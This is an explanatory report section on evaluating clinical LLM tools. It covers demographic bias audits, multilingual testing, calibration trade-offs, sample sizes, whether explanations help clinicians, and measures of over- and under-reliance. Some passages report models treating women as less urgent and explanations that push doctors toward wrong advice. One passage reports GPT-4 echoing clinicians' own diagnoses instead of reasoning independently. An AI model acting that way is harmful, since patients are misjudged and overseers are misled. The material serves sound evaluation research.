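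Telling a model to ignore demographics does not reliably prevent unequal treatment. When Young and Matthews added such an instruction to their triage prompt, Gemini 3 Flash became more even-handed, but DeepSeek still gave women the less urgent rating about twice as often as men. Two other models became much less stable. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, changed its rating in 38.1% of pairs, up from 9.9%.

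### Equity question sets and other languages

Comparing answers to two versions of a question can miss some biases. For example, a model might repeat a debunked claim about biological differences between races, which is wrong whoever asks. EquityMedQA, published by Pfohl and colleagues in 2024, contains seven sets of questions designed to provoke such answers. Physicians, health equity experts and members of the public then rate the answers for several kinds of bias. Feier and colleagues report that errors on their own equity tasks rose by 10–20% when they changed the patient's demographics, which they consider consistent with findings from EquityMedQA.

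Performance should also be tested separately by language. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 28,800 items in 15 languages, using professionally translated health information from the US government. In one task, the models had to decline a question if they were unsure. The small model Phi-4-mini scored 91% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but only 25% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali, for which there is less training text. DeepSeek-R1's score fell only from 91% to 84% between the same two groups of languages.

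Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models perform better in languages with more training text, but not all their measures follow this pattern. In a test of gender stereotypes, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled blanks with gender-neutral words 57% of the time in languages such as English and Spanish, 84% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, and 53% in the group that includes Swahili. Grammar may explain part of this, since Bengali pronouns have no gender.

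*CLINIC* is most relevant to tools that communicate with patients in their own language. In the six clinics, a doctor talks to a Somali-speaking patient through an interpreter and then writes the note in English. The tool therefore receives no Somali text, but the note may be shorter than one for an English-speaking patient.

### Comparing results for real patients

A labelled vignette usually contains every fact the model needs, with the same amount of detail for every patient. Real records differ in ways that changing a label cannot reproduce. Notes from interpreted visits can be short, as in the earlier warfarin example, and a patient who uses several clinics may have blood results the tool cannot access. Clinicians also describe patients differently. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit in which stigmatising language in a single sentence shifted the advice towards less aggressive care.

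Evaluators can measure these effects during silent running or by replaying old records. For each subgroup, they should report how often the tool is wrong, how often its errors could cause severe harm, how often it declines to answer, and how well calibrated it is. They should also record whether the visit used an interpreter, because a patient's preferred language alone does not show this, and compare how much information is missing in each group. If the tool does worse after interpreted visits, clinicians can add the missing facts to a sample of notes and run the tool on them again. If the gap disappears, better notes may help more than a different model.

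Biased records can also make the comparison misleading. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews used triage nurses' ratings as the reference. But they cite evidence that Black patients had received less urgent ratings than matched white patients, and *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that human triage errors differ by race and sex. A tool that copied those errors would appear accurate for these groups.

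Health outcomes are often a better reference, but they can have the same problem. Young and Matthews describe an algorithm, used for millions of patients, that predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill patients from other groups, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. In the urinary-infection clinics, a culture result is fairly objective, but only patients whose doctor ordered a culture have one. For a fair comparison, the clinics could order cultures for a random sample of patients from each group during the test.

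### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

An evaluator might want a tool to be equally well calibrated for every group and to miss the same share of sick patients in each. When a disease is more common in one group, the tool generally cannot do both. Suppose it gives each patient either a 60% or a 10% chance of a kidney infection, both probabilities are exactly right in both groups, and doctors treat only the patients with a 60% chance. A larger share of patients will be at 60% in the group where infection is more common, so doctors will miss a smaller share of the sick patients in that group.

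| | Group A (1,000 patients) | Group B (1,000 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a kidney infection | 300 | 150 |
| Told 60%: patients, of whom infected | 400, of whom 240 (60%) | 100, of whom 60 (60%) |
| Told 10%: patients, of whom infected | 600, of whom 60 (10%) | 900, of whom 90 (10%) |
| Infected patients the tool misses | 60 of 300 (20%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Healthy patients the tool flags | 160 of 700 (23%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |

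The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet it misses 20% of the infections in group A and 60% of those in group B. It could catch more infections in group B by moving some patients from the 10% category to the 60% category, but then fewer than 60% of the patients in the higher category would be infected. As Young and Matthews explain, Chouldechova proved that this conflict is unavoidable except in special cases, such as when the disease is equally common in both groups or the tool makes no mistakes.

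Evaluators therefore have to choose which measure matters more for the decision. If a missed infection could lead to sepsis, the clinics should limit the share of infections missed in each group, even if that means more false alarms. If doctors mainly use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check, calibration matters more.

Neither measure replaces the counterfactual audit. In the triage study, women and men with the same DeepSeek rating were admitted to hospital at rates only 1.3 percentage points apart. That gap was within the calibration limit, but the model still tended to rate a woman as less urgent than an otherwise identical man.

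### How many patients the tests need

Suppose a tool's true error rate is 10% in one group and 15% in another. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). The number of patients they need in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, and 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², which reflects the chosen significance level and power. This gives 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 683. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so the evaluators should plan for about 690 patients per group. Rare errors require far larger groups, with about 2,300 patients in each to distinguish severe-error rates of 1% and 2%.

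A paired audit needs fewer cases than an unpaired one because both versions of each case contain the same clinical facts. For example, changing a patient attribute might shift 7% of answers towards less care and 2% towards more.

n = 7.85 × [(0.07 + 0.02) − (0.07 − 0.02)²] / (0.07 − 0.02)²

This gives 275 pairs, and the more exact formula gives about 280. They must be 280 different cases, because repeating the same few cases shows only how the tool handles those cases. In the pain audit, Young and Matthews collected at least 30 pairs per comparison, but from only six cases of their own. With six cases, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.03, which is too large to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons.

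The six clinics' plan allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between patients who need an interpreter and others. If only 60 of the 300 vignettes describe patients who need one, the test is too small, because a tool that is right 90% of the time in both groups would by chance score more than 5 points lower for those patients in about one test out of eight. The clinics could instead write all 300 vignettes in two versions, one of which mentions an interpreter. That would be enough pairs to detect the shift above, but it would not show how the tool performs on shorter notes.

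A test with too few pairs can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not prove that the tool treats groups equally. The clinics should also check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the 5-point limit. If 4.5% of the 300 pairs shifted in each direction, the interval would extend about 3 points either side of zero, and the tool would pass.

Testing with real patients takes longer. Suppose the clinics see 40 suitable patients a week, six of whom need an interpreter. Because the group that doesn't need one is much larger, about 450 interpreted visits would be enough to distinguish error rates of 10% and 15%, but collecting them would take almost a year and a half. The clinics should therefore choose a few important subgroups in advance and pool their data with other clinics that use the same tool.

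### Whether clinicians narrow or widen the gap

Doctors' checks can widen the gap between patient groups in how often a tool's wrong advice affects them. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice for 10% of patients who speak English and 15% of those who need an interpreter. Suppose also that doctors catch 80% of the errors in the first group but only 50% in the second, because checking means calling the interpreter back. Wrong advice then affects 2% of the English speakers and 7.5% of the patients who need an interpreter. The second group is almost four times as likely to be affected, compared with one and a half times before the doctors' checks.

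A tool could also narrow an existing gap. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Advice that did not depend on sex might reduce that difference, but only if doctors followed it as often for women as for men.

To test this, evaluators can ask clinicians to work through vignettes, half of them with the tool and half without. Each vignette has two versions that differ in one attribute, and no clinician sees both. The evaluators then measure the gap in error rates between the two versions and check whether it changes when clinicians use the tool. If error rates are similar to those above, detecting a 5-point change in that gap would require about 1,400 decisions for each combination of version and tool use, or roughly 5,500 in total. The actual number would be higher because decisions by the same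 clinician tend to be similar.

The audits in this section examined only the models' answers, so they provide no direct evidence on this question. Gourabathina et al. and Liu et al. call for studies of how clinicians respond, and Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that Omar's team planned to pilot models in hospitals. The subgroup results of a trial in Kenyan clinics, discussed later with the other trials, provide more direct evidence. In the meantime, a hospital running a tool in limited live use can record how often its clinicians accept, change or reject the tool's advice for each patient group, and have other clinicians check a sample of those decisions.

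## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Clinicians may skip even a faithful explanation, or find it so convincing that they stop looking for mistakes. To learn whether an explanation helps, evaluators have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without it.

### Why good ratings are not enough

Clinicians' ratings of how clear or helpful an explanation is may not match its effect on their decisions, though ratings are much easier to collect than experimental results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists an LLM's advice in one of three formats. The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, yet diagnostic accuracy differed by almost ten percentage points between the best format and the worst.

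Trust ratings can also mislead. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* cites research in which people trusted an LLM's answers more when they included citations, even randomly chosen ones.

Agreement with the advice is also a poor measure, because more agreement is an improvement only when the diagnosis is right. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) found that LLM explanations made three experienced doctors significantly more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were judging, but they also found potential errors in 5% to 30% of the LLM's outputs.

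### How to run the experiment

Evaluators should give clinicians the same cases and the same advice, and randomly choose who also sees the explanation. Some of the advice must be wrong. Another group should get the cases without advice, to show whether the tool helps at all. The evaluators then score the final decisions separately for right and wrong advice, and record how long each decision took. Faster decisions are not always better, since heat maps on medical images have led radiologists to defer more quickly to wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

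An invented example shows why results for right and wrong advice need to be separate. Suppose doctors follow 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, and a persuasive explanation raises these figures to 90% and 50%. For simplicity, suppose also that doctors who reject right advice always decide incorrectly, and those who reject wrong advice always decide correctly.

| Tool's accuracy | Right decisions per 100, advice alone | Right decisions per 100, with explanation | Wrong advice followed per 100, without → with explanation |
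|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79 | 86 | 3 → 5 |
| 80% | 78 | 82 | 6 → 10 |
| 60% | 76 | 74 | 12 → 20 |

This explanation makes doctors worse at telling good advice from bad, but it still improves their overall accuracy whenever the tool is right more than two-thirds of the time. An evaluator who saw only doctors' overall accuracy with such a tool would conclude that the explanation improves their reasoning.

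Another useful check is to give some clinicians a meaningless explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this by shuffling the patient facts and the weights that the explanation assigned to them. The clinicians did not know the explanations were faulty. If a shuffled explanation changes decisions as much as a real one, clinicians are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

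The number of decisions on wrong advice determines how large the study must be. Evaluators need about 290 such decisions in each group to detect a fall from 30% to 20% in how often doctors follow wrong advice, according to the formula given earlier for comparing patient groups. If each doctor sees 20 cases, five of them with wrong advice, each group needs at least 58 doctors.

### Heat maps and a biased model

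Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the effect of explanations from image-based AI before LLM rationales were common. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospitalists, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read nine vignettes of hospitalized patients and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

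Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, a gain that combines the effects of both. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model, and explanations did not reduce the harm, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2023).

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that showed clinicians evidence of bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from these explanations, a clinician had to notice what was highlighted, realise that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and discount the prediction.

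Explanations may also add little when the model is sound. A review of imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% once they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

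### What LLM rationales add

Spitzer and colleagues report the most favourable result for LLM rationales. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without an LLM or with GPT-4 output in one of three formats. One format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another listed five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third gave step-by-step reasons for a single diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

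Step-by-step reasons raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no LLM and by 7.2 points over the diagnosis alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave reasons, in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. That one extra correct diagnosis could raise a radiologist's score by up to 5 points, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

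Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for differences in the LLM's correctness between formats, with mixed results. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the LLM was right. When the team analyzed only cases where the LLM's correctness was the same in every format, clinicians' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. However, this analysis also excluded the cases where advice made the most difference.

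The comparison with the plain diagnosis does not support the paper's conclusion that step-by-step reasons help physicians catch the LLM's errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons. With the plain diagnosis, they followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. They followed it much more often with the list of five diagnoses, at 63.3% and 80.0%, so step-by-step reasons look good mainly in comparison with the list. Each group made only about 100 decisions on wrong advice, too few to detect a modest difference.

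Primary-care physicians gained least from LLM explanations in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The 153 physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with the help of an image model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when physicians saw the prediction alone, and the gain was 17.7 points when they also saw the LLM's explanation. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The averages support this, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

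Wrong predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy in any group, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. Medical students given the same task relied on the AI more. But the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Members of the public did an easier task, telling melanomas from harmless moles, and were right 69.7% of the time without help. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 points with an LLM's explanation.

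One clear benefit of the explanations was that physicians' confidence better reflected their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with LLM explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who recognizes that they may be wrong can order a test or refer the patient. But the benefit may depend on timing. When the AI's answer came before the physician's own, the share of physicians who were wrong every time the AI was wrong rose by 19 percentage points with LLM explanations, more than with any other format. This measure is rough because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions.

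Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a retrieval system's answer and sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they had been right and the system was wrong, they gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the system, and in 2 of 25 where they did not.

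Those numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the difference. No group saw the answers without citations, and a physician who finds a wrong answer plausible may judge its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues propose a better test, in which both right and wrong answers are shown with sources that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, or with no sources.

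### A simulation of gastrointestinal bleeding

Clinicians can also question an LLM instead of reading a fixed explanation. Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*, with physicians and medical students who managed simulated patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract. A central decision is whether a patient's risk is low enough to send them home. The participants used a dashboard showing a machine-learning model's risk prediction, and some, chosen at random, also received GutGPT, an LLM that could answer questions about the prediction and clinical guidelines.

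GutGPT made the system easier to use, and answers with detailed citations improved trust. In interviews, participants described it as a team member they used to confirm their first impressions and think through borderline decisions. The trial randomized access to GutGPT but not the presence of citations, so the evidence that citations improved trust is weaker than the evidence that GutGPT improved ease of use. Neither finding shows that participants sent the right patients home. The finding about trust, together with the dermatology results, is a reason to check whether citations also make wrong advice harder to reject.

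### What clinicians want, and what happens when explanations disagree

Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 17 papers that had sought clinicians' feedback on working decision-support systems. They identify the high mental effort that explanations require and their poor fit with clinical reasoning as persistent barriers to adoption.

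Long written rationales may share these faults. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed 12 clinicians as they worked through complex vignettes and described what they were doing. The clinicians typically scanned the LLM's answer for one detail that confirmed their view, then moved on. Instead of text, they preferred visual layouts that matched how they think, and they disliked probabilistic language. They engaged more critically when they could inspect and compare the reasoning at a glance. These findings from only 12 participants need further testing, but they suggest that evaluators should record which parts of an explanation clinicians read.

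When a tool offers two kinds of explanation, they can conflict. For example, a feature-attribution method might assign most of the weight to a patient's flank pain, while the LLM's written reasons emphasise the fever. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that different methods often conflict in this way for the same model and case. A doctor has no easy way to tell which explanation is right, or whether the conflict makes the advice less reliable.

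Mishra and colleagues ran a related experiment outside medicine, in which 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI's help. Along with the AI's overall advice, some participants saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. The team arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People followed the advice more when they saw the assessments agree, even though agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing disagreement did not change their decisions.

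Written explanations improved accuracy in the same experiment, but they did so by making people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The invented table above shows the same pattern for a tool that is right 75% of the time. Doctors may react differently from people pricing cars, but a hospital should not assume that doctors will treat a visible conflict as a warning. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict and telling users what it means for the system's reliability. Before anyone can honestly tell users that, evaluators have to measure whether the tool is wrong more often when its explanations conflict.

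### Whether a clinical tool needs to explain itself

Supporters of explanation argue that doctors are accountable for their decisions and so need reasons they can defend. The US condition that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation reflects this concern. Supporters also argue that explanations expose errors. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends that evaluators examine which inputs matter most across many cases. If race or age has a disproportionate influence, the model may be biased. The checklist also suggests comparing the inputs behind right and wrong predictions.

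Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took the opposing view in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, arguing that current explanation methods may not deliver transparency, trust or protection from bias in individual decisions, and should not replace rigorous validation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) applies this position to LLMs and draws on the philosopher Alex John London's comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because clinical studies show that they help particular patients. On this view, doctors need the same kind of evidence about an AI tool, including evidence of the kinds of cases where it tends to fail.

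The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug's composition stays the same after its trial, whereas a supplier can replace an LLM within months. A trial also gives an average, so a doctor who knows that a tool is right 90% of the time still has to decide whether its advice is wrong for a particular patient. Explanations of individual recommendations might help doctors recognise wrong advice, but experiments so far offer little evidence that they do. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* also cites a study of antidepressant choice in which some explanations seemed to make clinicians more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

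An AI's performance figures may help doctors as much as explanations do. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received an AI's advice with one of three additions, which were its performance figures, the contribution of each symptom, or similar cases. Average sensitivity was between 60% and 62% in all three groups, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical rule. Despite its title, the study doesn't show that case-level explanations caused the improvement, because the group that saw only performance figures did as well as the other two.

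Despite these results, developers can still use explanations to look for patterns across thousands of cases. A doctor held accountable for a decision who repeats an unfaithful rationale gives a plausible defence that may have nothing to do with why the tool gave its advice. Facts about the patient and evidence of how the tool performs in similar cases would make a stronger defence.

A tool can help with the first of these without describing its own reasoning. If it lists the drugs and test results it used, a doctor can see at once that warfarin is missing. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on being able to verify a claim themselves than on receiving an explanation. The six clinics could test this by giving one group of doctors a short list of the patient facts behind the advice and another group a full written rationale. Some of the cases would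 deliberately omit a drug or include an outdated kidney result.

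## Measuring when clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, treats it as something to measure separately from trust and reliance.

Hospitals usually count on clinicians to catch an AI tool's mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that this assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

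### The two-step test

In a two-step test, a clinician answers a case unaided, sees the tool's advice, and then answers again. Suppose one clinician does this for 100 cases.

| Before the advice | Cases | After the advice | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and tool both right | 65 | Clinician keeps the right answer | 65 |
| Only the tool right | 20 | Clinician accepts 12 of the 20 helpful corrections | 12 |
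| Only the clinician right | 10 | Clinician resists 6 of the 10 harmful ones | 6 |
| Neither right | 5 | Clinician stays wrong | 0 |

The clinician alone scores 75 (65 + 10) and the tool alone scores 85 (65 + 20). Together they score 83, so the advice helps, but copying the tool every time would have helped slightly more. Perfect reliance, or always siding with whichever is right, would score 95.

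The clinician falls 12 cases short of that, eight by rejecting right advice and four by accepting wrong advice. Each kind of error has its own rate:

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / cases where only the tool was right = 8/20 = 40%

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted / cases where only the clinician was right = 4/10 = 40%

Researchers often report the opposite shares, which Schemmer and colleagues named relative AI reliance (12/20, or 60%) and relative self-reliance (6/10, also 60%). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. The calculation excludes the 65 cases where the clinician and the tool were both right because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out, a clinician who already agreed with the tool has given no clear sign of relying on it.

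In this example the two rates are equal, but under-reliance loses twice as many right answers because there are twice as many cases in which only the tool is right as cases in which only the clinician is right. The final score is 65 + 20 × (share of helpful corrections accepted) + 10 × (share of harmful ones resisted). Raising the first share from 60% to 70% would add two right answers, and raising the second by the same amount would add one.

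The eight patients whose doctor rejected correct advice get the same care they would have had without the tool, but the four whose doctor abandoned a correct answer are worse off because the clinic uses it. If one of those four has sepsis, and the 12 successful corrections concern the timing of follow-up visits, the tool may do more harm than good despite a net gain of eight correct answers. Graders should therefore rate the potential harm of every changed decision.

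Reporting only how often clinicians switch to the tool's answer doesn't show whether they follow good advice and reject bad advice. Suppose three clinicians see the same 100 cases, and in the five where clinician and tool are both wrong, they give the same answer.

| | Helpful corrections accepted (of 20) | Harmful ones accepted (of 10) | Switches (of 30 disagreements) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
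| Clinician A | 12 | 4 | 16 | 83 |
| Clinician B | 16 | 0 | 16 | 91 |
| Clinician C | 8 | 8 | 16 | 75 |

All three switch equally often, but clinician C gains nothing from a tool that is right more often than they are.

A hundred cases can illustrate the method but are too few for firm conclusions. If clinicians accept four of ten harmful suggestions, the true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Evaluators can get more useful cases by planting wrong advice or by pooling data from many clinicians.

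For treatment plans, the test works better when evaluators score each action separately. With an answer key like NOHARM's, they can record whether each necessary action appears in the clinician's first plan, the tool's plan and the clinician's final plan. If the clinician first omits a necessary blood test, then adds it after the tool recommends it, that counts as a helpful correction.

### Specialists who kept their own answers

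When specialists have taken this test with image-based AI, under-reliance has often been the larger problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The AI's advice was wrong for five lesions, and the dermatologists knew it was right about 80% of the time.

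In a study by Küper and colleagues, participants accepted only 139 of 1,384 helpful corrections from an AI (10%) and resisted 487 of 569 harmful ones (86%). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. Copying the AI every time would have given 79%. Based on the reported counts, accepting every helpful correction and rejecting every harmful one would have given 90%.

The scoring may explain part of this stubbornness. The dermatologists answered on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and any answer from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A doctor who moved from 20 to 55 after the AI correctly warned of cancer would count as having rejected the advice, but might well have ordered a biopsy in practice.

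*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar pattern among doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet. The doctors corrected a mistake after correct advice in 8% of cases, but disregarded correct advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16%.

Expertise seems to help clinicians reject wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that reported results separately for right and wrong advice. In some of them, experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice from the AI. The same confidence could also lead a doctor to dismiss right advice, so an evaluator should never report the over-reliance rate alone.

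### Two early trials with GPT-4

The first well-known trials of LLM advice compared physicians who had GPT-4 with physicians who did not, instead of using a two-step test. They reached different conclusions.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians up to six difficult diagnostic cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The same lead researchers tested management decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Physicians worked through five cases, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance, and received the information in stages. In both trials, all physicians could also use their normal reference sources.

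| | Diagnosis trial (2024) | Management trial (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 92 |
| Score with GPT-4 | 76% (median) | 43% (mean) |
| Score without GPT-4 | 74% (median) | 36% (mean) |
| Estimated difference (95% confidence interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% (median) | 44% (mean) |
| Time per case with GPT-4 | No clear difference | About two minutes longer |

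The two trials' results conflict less than the headlines suggest. The diagnosis trial was designed to detect a difference of eight points, and its confidence interval includes the 6.5 points found in the management trial. If the two scales are comparable, the estimates differ by 4.5 points, with an interval from about −3 to 12. There could be a real but modest benefit in both trials, with chance explaining the difference between their results.

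The difference between the tasks may also explain part of the gap. A physician often has to abandon their own diagnosis to benefit from GPT-4, but on a management question they can keep their plan and add a test or follow-up visit that the chatbot mentions. The management trial's grading favoured such additions because it credited every reasonable item and deducted nothing for wrong ones. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for answer length, the benefit fell to 3.7 points, although the adjustment may also have removed some of the real benefit. In a separate rating, 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it were judged to carry severe potential harm.

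The extra two minutes explain little of the benefit, which was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time. But physicians may think harder about a case when they stop to consult a chatbot. To test this, the team suggests adding a group that has no LLM but gets a prompt to pause and consider other factors.

In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 scored 92% alone, while physicians using it scored 76%. The researchers had refined the prompts they used to test GPT-4 alone, but most of the physicians had little practice with LLMs and some may have received worse answers. The gap could therefore reflect both poor prompting and physicians rejecting good advice. To separate the two, researchers would need to grade the answers GPT-4 gave each physician.

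### A redesigned workflow

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, though Sánchez, in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes the 2024 study as the only one. The newer trial reused the 2024 study's cases and scoring but changed how clinicians worked with the AI. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case separately from the clinician, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and critique each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone did about as well as in the earlier trial, so the clinicians' improvement probably came from the way it presented its advice.

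Among the clinicians who answered before seeing the advice, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The 75% was this group's own first score, so some of the improvement could come from looking at the case again. A control group that gets a second look without advice would show how much.

The trial also exposed a problem specific to LLMs. GPT-4 was supposed to list diagnoses independently, but it appears to have drawn on what the clinician typed. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, but only 3% of the time when GPT-4 did. In a two-step test, the tool should therefore give its advice before it receives the clinician's answer, because it may otherwise endorse the clinician's mistakes.

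Seeing the AI's answer first improved final diagnoses and next steps by 8.9 points. This seems to conflict with the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which physicians deferred more to the AI when its answer came first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the team had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians. Both results make sense if the tools differ in quality. A clinician who would score 75% alone will usually do better by deferring to an AI that scores about 90%, but will also accept more of its errors.

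### Sound suggestions that physicians left out

The best recent evidence of under-reliance on an LLM comes from the physician study that Wu and colleagues ran alongside the NOHARM benchmark. In April 2026, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. Each did two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chatbot, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial clinical AI products. The order varied between physicians. The team scored the plans with the same severity-weighted F1 it used for the models' plans.

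Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but still lower than the leading LLMs working alone. Some never opened the chatbot, and those who did sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. Sending more messages was not associated with a better score.

The chat transcripts show that much of the benefit was lost because physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so the physicians and the model had each contributed something the other missed.

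That calculation gives an upper limit on what better reliance could achieve. The scoring inflates it, because most severe errors on NOHARM are omissions and the ratings don't include the cost of extra tests. The strict grader may also deduct points from a physician who would have told the patient when to seek help but did not type it.

Physicians may leave out a suggestion because they disagreed with it, but they may also have skimmed past it or thought it too obvious to write down. These reasons call for different remedies, so evaluators should ask physicians about a sample of the suggestions they left out. If most omissions come from skimming, a shorter answer with the urgent actions at the top might help more than a better model.

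The team randomly assigned access to AI, so the study supports a firm conclusion about the effect of access. The larger gap between physicians who used AI and those who did not is weaker evidence, because physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested the opposite failure in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026). The 44 participating physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. A randomly chosen half got the original recommendations. The other half got recommendations with deliberate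 errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

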